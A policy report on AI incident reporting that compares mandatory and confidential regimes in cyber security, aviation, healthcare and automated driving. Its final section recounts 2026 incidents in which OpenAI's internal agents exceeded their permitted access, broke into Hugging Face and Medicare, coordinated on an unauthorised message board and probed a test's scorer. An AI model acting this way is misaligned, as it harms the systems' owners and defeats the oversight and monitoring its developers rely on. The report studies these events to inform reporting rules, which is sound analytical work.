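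Broad triggers have drawbacks. At CISA's public meetings in June 2026, several speakers warned that the proposed CIRCIA rule would swamp the agency with reports of little value. Others complained about duplicate reporting. CIRCIA excuses operators that send a substantially similar report to another federal agency, but the proposed rule did not name any existing requirement that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Similarly, SB 53 allows California to let developers comply by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal standard.

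Much of this burden comes from the number of forms and recipients rather than from the trigger. A single report sent to every authority concerned would make a broad trigger much easier to comply with.

### When AI's part is unclear

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the FAA caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But organisations are hurrying to patch software flaws that AI has found, and a hurried patch can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

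Whether that makes the NSA's outage an AI incident depends on the definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of AI directly or indirectly disrupts critical infrastructure. Read literally, that could include a bad patch for a flaw that AI found. The EU definition probably excludes it, because a tool that correctly finds a flaw has not malfunctioned. SB 53 is narrower still, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. The same wording appears in the whistleblower provisions reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*.

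For incident reporting, it is more useful to ask whether changing the AI, or how people use it, would prevent a repeat than to ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI. By the second test, which is the usual test of causation, AI was arguably a cause at the NSA, because the agency might not have installed a patch that week without it. But so were the people who wrote the flawed code and those who tested the patch. Better testing of patches would probably do more to prevent a repeat there than changing the AI or how people use it.

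Gomez and colleagues' first criterion is whether AI played a causal role, but they allow for different levels of confidence. This is essential because a company that had to prove AI was the cause could avoid reporting by not investigating. Article 73 accepts a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link and, after a death, mere suspicion. Even so, a provider that has never connected its system with a blackout can say that it was not aware of a serious incident and that the reporting period has therefore not begun.

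A safer rule would require infrastructure operators to report every serious disruption, whatever its cause, and to state separately whether AI's involvement is known, suspected, ruled out or not yet investigated. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database already does something similar by marking some of its technical-cause labels as "known" or "potential". Under such a rule, the NSA could have listed AI as a possible indirect cause and Microsoft could have ruled it out, without either needing to settle the definition first.

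Later findings could then change the entry if the evidence still exists. The AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that this may be too short for attacks carried out gradually, for example by planting false information in an agent's memory.

### Proposals for a common format

Authorities can't combine reports that describe the same kind of event in different terms. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, including the date, the harm, the AI model and the task it was doing. Seven of the items are mandatory. The Commission said in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that it wants Article 73 reporting to align with the OECD's work.

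The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed its reporting format specifically for a mandatory system. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the format covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The CSET format builds on the OECD definition but also covers near misses, which makes it the better starting point for infrastructure, though the OECD's short mandatory core is easier to fill in within two or three days.

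Neither proposal requires everyone to classify incidents in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues point out that one classification can record why a system failed and another can record what harm it did, and that a database can use both. It is harder to let legal definitions differ, because they decide who has to report. It is also unclear how to count repeated failures. The 40 power cuts could be one incident or 40, and a country that counts them as one will look far safer than a country that counts them as 40.

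Reports about agents need more detail than either list includes. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, recommends recording every step that led to the incident, including the agent's messages, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and the tasks it passed to other agents. With that record, an investigator could tell whether the agent at the water company followed its user's orders, obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file, or did neither.

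Such a file would also be useful to attackers. At CISA's meetings, some participants objected to collecting details of operators' systems and unfixed weaknesses in one place. Splitting the report in two would be sensible. The company could send the same short form to every authority within days and keep the technical record, under a legal duty to preserve it, until investigators ask for it.

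## What compulsory and voluntary reporting systems have captured

Even if every company used the same form, the number of reports an authority received would be a poor guide to the number of incidents. It depends on three things:

reports = incidents × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it

This table uses invented figures for two electricity companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
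|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 200 | 80 |
| Chance that staff notice an incident | 30 percent | 90 percent |
| Chance that they report one they notice | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Reports | 12 | 54 |

Company B has fewer than half as many incidents as company A but sends more than four times as many reports. A regulator that inspected the company with more reports would choose the one with fewer incidents, which would give company B's managers a reason to report less. Trends can also mislead. If company A installed better monitoring and noticed twice as many incidents, its reports would double without any change in safety.

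Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents, as in the earlier example of automated monitors and user reports, can show roughly how many incidents both missed. The estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of incidents that appear on both.

The error can be large if serious incidents tend to appear on every list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 serious and 180 minor incidents occur in a year. Companies report 18 of each. Newspapers cover 18 serious incidents and nine minor ones, and the two lists share 16 serious incidents and one minor one. The formula gives 36 × 27 ÷ 17, or about 57 incidents, when there were 200. Applying the formula separately to each type gives about 20 serious and 162 minor incidents, which is much closer. But the estimate for minor incidents depends on a single shared case, and a second shared case would have halved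 it.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, therefore began receiving the reports instead in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

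NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from each report, and the person who sent it gets a dated receipt. If the FAA later learns of a violation from another source, that person can use the receipt to avoid a fine or suspension. To qualify, they must have filed the report within ten days, the violation must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still put the violation on record.

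A study of the first 28,000 or so reports found that over 70 percent involved a failure to pass on information, mostly in spoken communication. Accident investigations would have revealed this slowly, because someone usually corrects a misheard altitude before anyone is hurt.

ASRS cannot show how often pilots make altitude errors. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed the wrong altitude has much more reason to file a report than one who is sure nobody noticed. Better radar monitoring could therefore increase reports of altitude errors even if pilots made fewer of them. NASA treats the number of reports about a type of event as the minimum number that occurred.

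To measure rates of hazardous events, NASA surveyed about 24,000 pilots by telephone between 2001 and 2004, asking how much they had flown recently and which events they had encountered. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the survey had found at least twice as many bird strikes, near-collisions and runway incursions as other government systems, and that NASA was withholding the results partly because they might damage public confidence. A National Research Council panel later found flaws in the survey and advised against using the released data to estimate rates. The approach was still sound, because such a survey does not depend on pilots choosing to report events.

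### Harm that hospitals did not record

Hospitals offer a better test, because researchers can compare incident reports with patients' medical records. The inspector general of the US health department made this comparison in a January 2012 report. Doctors had reviewed the records of a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, and found that about 27 percent of such patients had suffered harm from their care. The inspector general then asked the hospitals which of those events their own incident reporting systems had captured.

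The reporting systems had captured an estimated 14 percent of events. Staff had not thought another 61 percent needed reporting, and the remaining 25 percent were of a kind they normally reported but had missed. Most of the unreported events were therefore left out because staff did not recognise them as incidents, which a promise of immunity would do little to change.

A second report that July looked at compulsory reporting to state governments. About 60 percent of the harmful events had happened in states with a reporting system, but only 12 percent of all events met the states' definitions, and hospitals had reported just 1 percent. The definitions were so narrow that hospitals in these states did not have to report most events. Hospitals reported only about one in 12 of the events that did qualify, mainly because staff had never identified the others internally.

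In 2011 David Classen and colleagues compared three methods of detecting harm to patients, using 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Trained reviewers searched the records for clues such as an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery, then read further, and found 354 of the 393 harmful events the study identified. Software that screened discharge codes found 35, and voluntary reports contained four.

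Voluntary reporting is more useful than the 1 percent capture rate suggests. The reviewers counted fairly minor harms, including known side effects of correct treatment, from which a hospital may learn little. Medical records also leave out most near misses. If a nurse notices the wrong drug in time and puts it back, the record may show only that the patient received the right one.

An infrastructure operator could run a similar check on its AI. When the electricity company reviews its quarterly sample of switching plans, it could also count how many of the bad ones its engineers had reported. This would measure how likely engineers are to notice and report a bad plan, which the company would otherwise have to guess.

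### Late and missing device reports

A legal duty to report does not guarantee prompt reports. In a 2025 study in the BMJ, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than 4.4 million reports that medical-device manufacturers had sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent within the usual 30-day limit and about 9 percent after more than 180 days. About 15 percent had missing or invalid dates, so the study could not determine whether they were late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could substantially reduce late reporting by pursuing a few companies.

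The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported, and these may be the larger problem for AI. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked for reports on 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943, over 98 percent of which concerned fewer than five devices. The scarcity of reports on the other 800 or so is more likely because doctors seldom recognise the devices' failures than because the devices are very safe. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has an obvious malfunction to report.

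The reports that regulators do receive often lack the detail needed to tell whether AI contributed to a problem. In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 safety reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that AI might have contributed in 25 percent of them. They could not tell in another 35 percent. The FDA's form predates these devices and has no natural place to record, for example, that a hospital's patients differed from the training data.

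### Crash reports for automated cars

Automated driving has the most developed compulsory reporting system for any kind of AI. Before 2021, manufacturers sent NHTSA some information about deaths and injuries, but only quarterly and only if someone had alleged a defect. The data did not show which vehicles had automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

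In June 2021 the agency issued the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes if automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact. The order covers automated driving systems such as Waymo's, which do all the driving within set limits. It also covers "Level 2" systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

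The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order, but NHTSA relaxed it instead.

| | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
| Level 2 crash that only led to a vehicle being towed | Report in five days | No report |
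| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Report every crash | Report if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Crash involving two companies covered by the order | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |
| Month without crashes | Report that there were none | No report |

The agency dropped the one-day deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days, and because most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. This argument is reasonable for cars but would be weaker for an attack on a water system, where an early warning could help the next target.

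NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) runs for three years from April 2025. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep its crash-reporting order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. In its notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency responded to 14 public comments, most of which supported an extension. Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting essential in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

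Reporting under the order is cheap. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file about 9,600 initial and updated reports a year, and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare. At the agency's hourly rates, that comes to around $2.4 million a year in labour for the whole industry. A serious AI incident would take longer to describe than most car crashes, but the estimate suggests that a short form need not be burdensome.

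### What the crash reports made possible

The reports have been most useful for starting investigations. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in about 2.4 million cars after receiving four reports of crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four reports are too few to calculate a rate, but they were enough to suggest a pattern. Under the older rules, the agency might have received the same information months later or not at all.

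A larger investigation shows how much work remains after crashes are reported. Before closing its main Autopilot inquiry in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside about half for reasons such as insufficient data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot being off. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. By the time the inquiry closed, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers were paying attention.

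NHTSA calls its crash-reporting order an early-warning mechanism and says it is not designed for comparing companies. In 2026 it declined to require companies to report mileage or near misses, saying either would add to the burden. Fleet operators could easily add mileage. Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. Near misses are harder to define, but without them the order does not cover incidents such as Waymo vehicles driving into closed freeway lanes.

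### Why the crash counts are hard to compare

The notes on NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explain why the public crash counts should be interpreted carefully. A single crash can appear more than once if several companies report it or one company updates its report, and the agency cannot always match the entries. Companies have sometimes classified Level 2 systems as fully automated, or the reverse. First reports can be incomplete because companies must report allegations before checking the facts. They must send any new information they receive but do not have to look for more.

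The largest distortion comes from differences in what companies can detect. A car with a constant data connection may notify its maker of a crash within minutes. Makers of less connected cars may hear about a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the automation was on. The maker with better data will therefore report more crashes, even if its cars are just as safe.

Tesla has unusually good data for a maker of Level 2 systems, but the data still miss many crashes. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot inquiry, it said Tesla's remote data mostly covered crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment.

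Tesla accounts for roughly 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 reported Tesla crashes for July 2026, the highest monthly figure so far, including four fatal ones. The narrower rules of 2025 should have reduced the count, so they can't explain the record. But Tesla's systems probably cover more miles than any other maker's, as Lambert acknowledges, so the figures do not show that the systems have become more dangerous. A report also means only that the system was on shortly before the crash, not that it was the cause.

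NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, says that the company also reported numerous crashes "several months or more" after they occurred. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault, according to Claims Journal (2025). Late reports make the most recent months look safer than they were, which could delay the discovery of a fault in a new software release.

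NHTSA sees the full reports, but companies may ask it to keep three fields from the public: the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the description of what happened. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the description in 99.9 percent of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Such a large difference between companies in the same business makes it hard to believe that all of Tesla's descriptions contain trade secrets.

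Electrek's reporters have been working around the redactions by matching the remaining details to local news stories. They convert the time of each crash to local time, compare it with the time police gave, and check the city, the vehicle and whether anyone died. By November 2026 they had identified three more fatal crashes (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

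Comparing the two overlapping lists cannot show how many crashes Tesla failed to report, because local newspaper reporters did not know that the automation was on and covered the crashes as ordinary accidents. To estimate the number missing, researchers would need a record of automation use that does not depend on Tesla, such as data that crash investigators took directly from the cars.

### What Cruise left out

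The most serious known breach of the order involved a report that was filed on time. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud. They relied on a video of the crash to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, as did the update ten days later.

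California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. A second recipient exposed the omission, which is an argument against relying on one report to one authority unless the authorities share what they receive.

| Authority | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | June 2024 |
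| NHTSA | $1.5 million, with a plan to improve reporting | September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted filing a false report | November 2024 |

Fines of about $2.1 million are small for a company the size of General Motors, and losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days and cut about a quarter of its staff that December. General Motors ended its robotaxi funding a year later, though it cited cost and competition.

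Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that senior managers had intended to deceive them. Cruise had met its reporting deadlines, but the omission was punishable because the company had a duty to report fully and truthfully. A voluntary scheme would not have imposed that duty.

### Databases built from press coverage

Most kinds of AI have no reporting requirement like NHTSA's order. Three public databases partly fill this gap, drawing mainly on news stories. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts submissions and groups stories about the same event. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically. AIAAIC, an independent repository, also records controversies, such as objections to a surveillance system that nobody has shown to have caused harm.

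The databases are useful for finding examples and new types of failure, but they are much weaker as a measure of how often things go wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness by comparing AIID's monthly count of automated-vehicle incidents with the collisions that companies testing such vehicles must report to California's DMV. Between January 2019 and February 2025, AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions.

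The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199. The study also used each source separately to assign every month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The sources agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

The comparison has flaws. AIID's list includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas with human drivers, so part of the mismatch comes from what each source covers. The paper also refers to 85 months in a period that contains 74. Neither problem is likely to hide a strong relationship. Press coverage should be at its best for driverless cars, which crash in public, while a faulty forecast inside a power company would attract far less attention.

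Abraham and colleagues also show why exposure, meaning how much people use a system, matters. From December 2020 to November 2024, AIID's monthly count was roughly flat while companies drove more miles, so incidents per mile appeared to fall. The count alone would not have revealed this decline, which was small enough to be due to chance.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately, then checking which grew faster. Its main example is Americans talking to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

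| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that were harmful | 60 percent | 33 percent |

By these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but total harm grew. The public databases would have given a very different picture. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

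The estimates are rough because they rely on OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT and assume that other chatbots behaved similarly, which may be wrong for companion chatbots popular with teenagers. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell at 58.6 percent, and the chance that both had risen at 9.8 percent. The remaining 31.6 percent was inconclusive.

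The method also failed for AI-assisted cyberattacks, where infrastructure operators most need it. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. Exposure is much easier to measure for AI that an operator installs. The electricity company logs every plan its adviser produces, so a reporting rule could require it to report the total number of plans along with the incidents.

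### Why aviation uses both

Mandatory reporting works best for events that are hard to hide and easy to define, such as a death, a crash or a destroyed transformer. It brings in reports from companies that would never volunteer them, and it lets an authority punish omissions. It is less good at making companies candid, because a company that expects a penalty will have its lawyers check each sentence and can lawfully leave out whatever the definition does not cover.

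Confidential reporting can capture errors such as a mechanic nearly fitting the wrong part or an air traffic controller mishearing a call. Often the only record of the event is that person's memory, so a legal duty to report it would be almost impossible to enforce. But a confidential scheme depends on who chooses to report, and it gives the authorities no way to act against those who don't.

How much other engineers can learn from a report also depends on what it keeps confidential. ASRS withholds people's names but publishes their accounts of what happened. Engineers can learn very little from Tesla's public crash reports, which name the company but leave out the account.

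American aviation therefore has a separate channel for each purpose. Airlines must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, and its investigators establish what happened. Staff can confidentially tell NASA about the many more events in which nobody was hurt. After an accident, investigators can search these reports to see whether others had met the same hazard. A similar arrangement for AI in infrastructure would need a recipient with no power to punish operators or their staff. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could act on many of the risks such reports reveal, without new powers specific to AI.

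Collecting reports is not enough to prevent accidents, even in aviation. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined records that the FAA already held for October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport had been less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

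## The 2026 AI agent breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had told the agents to break in, but they went beyond their permitted access while trying to complete their tasks. No law clearly required OpenAI to tell either victim, so the company largely decided for itself what to disclose and when.

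### How the Hugging Face breach became public

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's account, dates the first recovered action to the early hours of 9 July and the entry into the company's production systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. According to *What happened*, an online account of the case, Hugging Face said the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" but did not know whose system it was.

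OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, according to a technical report it published in August. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found evidence that the company's agents were the intruder, and they told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, within the two to 15 days that EU and Californian rules normally allow.

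Parts of the account in that first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) later changed. OpenAI described one of the models involved as "pre-release", but said a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. OpenAI also said the agents had broken in to get the answers to a test of hacking ability, but outside reviewers later concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. These changes are no sign of bad faith, since OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, but they show why a reporting rule should call for a quick first report and a fuller one later.

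OpenAI took another five weeks to publish a fuller account. By 24 July, executives at other AI companies were pressing for details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI published the 37-page report on 26 August.

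### The warnings before July

The August report revealed that OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem well before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the message board's significance |
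| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Shut down the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the same service | Stopped the test and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

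Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

These were capability tests, so OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and says the company is still reviewing how it detected and responded to these events. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the monitoring in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a way to detect the intrusion sooner but was not using it on the tests where agents were most likely to misbehave.

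Critics give OpenAI less credit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning. The complaint about the models is a little unfair, because OpenAI's summary of the same date quotes the agents repeatedly. The lack of employees' reasoning is more serious. Outsiders still don't know what the on-call staff thought was happening on 27 June or why they let the test continue, and another company would need to know that to avoid repeating the mistake.

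### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

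OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. On either account, the review excluded the events in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. The reviewers could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not why the company had taken so long to stop them.

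The reviewers took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they point out in the text. A bigger limitation was that they had too much material to read themselves and had to leave much of it to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

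METR says its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation will face the same pressure. Giving accident investigators a legal right to enter would remove that pressure and let them choose which dates to examine. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar episodes, which would have extended this review back to May.

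### Eighty-three days to an email about Medicare

The Medicare breach came earlier but took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The Australian government released these in parliament in November at a senator's request.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. (Some accounts use the American date, 18 June.) OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

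OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 26 August the company published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach. On 10 September, 83 days after the Medicare breach, it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where the public can report security weaknesses. In it, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had done and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Staff read it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After a weekend, they began testing whether the weakness was real, and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the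 email.

In OpenAI's defence, that inbox exists to receive reports of weaknesses, and the email contained most of what a technician would need. But OpenAI's agent had used the weakness to take data, which researchers who report weaknesses usually have not done. The company had handled the events of early July similarly. On 6 July it told the supplier of the compromised internal service about the flaw its agents had exploited, and the next day it resumed testing. In both cases OpenAI had a routine for reporting faulty software, but apparently none for reporting that its agents had broken into something.

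Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at a press conference at the United Nations, according to White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* (24 September). Government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it first. Albanese said the company had taken too long, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to members of parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

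### What the Rapid Review found

The government's own inquiry criticised both sides. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that OpenAI's "initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate", though it describes the company as constructive since then. It argues that governments depend on AI developers for prompt and detailed information because developers know best what their models can do and how they behave.

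The review also finds that the government's procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the breach was a new kind of incident, so nobody considered its wider implications early on. The review recommends better information sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. That would help with the nine-day delay, most of which came after staff had read the email.

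According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Services Australia and several other agencies involved in cyber security took part in the review, so the government was partly judging its own work. The government was also slow to publish the results. Albanese released the 18 recommendations on 10 November without the findings, and the full report appeared later.

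The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but agreeing to consider a reporting duty does not create one or set a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). AI safety legislation is due in 2027.

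### Late detection and late reporting

A reporting deadline can only shorten the time between discovering a breach and reporting it. The two cases differ greatly in how much of the delay came after discovery.

| Period | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's discovery of it | 11 days | Up to 54 days |
| From discovery to telling the victim | Less than a day | At least 29 days |
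| From telling the victim to public disclosure | 1 day | About 14 days |

At Hugging Face, almost all of the delay was in detection, so a reporting deadline would have made little difference. The Medicare breach involved delays in both detection and reporting. If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour deadline from 12 August, Services Australia would have received the email by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. Under California's usual 15-day deadline, it would have received the email by 27 August, after 69 days. Even an immediate report would have arrived 54 days after the breach. These figures assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. It may have known earlier, in which case more of the delay was in reporting and a deadline would have helped more.

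Deadlines can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI learned about the Medicare breach by searching its old records. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, so it could not have missed a deadline. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to monitor agents during internal testing and, after a serious incident, to search past records for similar cases.

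If the reporting period starts when a company "discovers" an incident, the rule must also define whose knowledge counts. One OpenAI team saw agents on the internet in late May, but the people responsible for incident response did not understand the significance until July. The period would start in May if any employee's knowledge is enough, but if senior staff must first understand what happened, poor internal communication gives the company extra time. The rule should probably count what front-line staff know, since the company can fix its own communications and the victim can't.

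### Which rules would have applied

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI would have had until 3 or 4 August, but California said the breach fell below the threshold | OpenAI would have had until 27 August, but the breach fits none of the four categories |
| EU code for general-purpose models | OpenAI would have had until 24 or 25 July, if the code reached the models involved | OpenAI would have had until 17 August, but it is doubtful that the code covers an internal agent and an Australian victim |
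| CIRCIA, if it had been in force | Hugging Face would have had until about 16 July, if it counts as critical infrastructure | Would not apply to an Australian agency |
| New York's RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Same threshold as SB 53 | Same threshold as SB 53 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act would probably not have applied to either case, because neither involved a high-risk system as the Act defines one.

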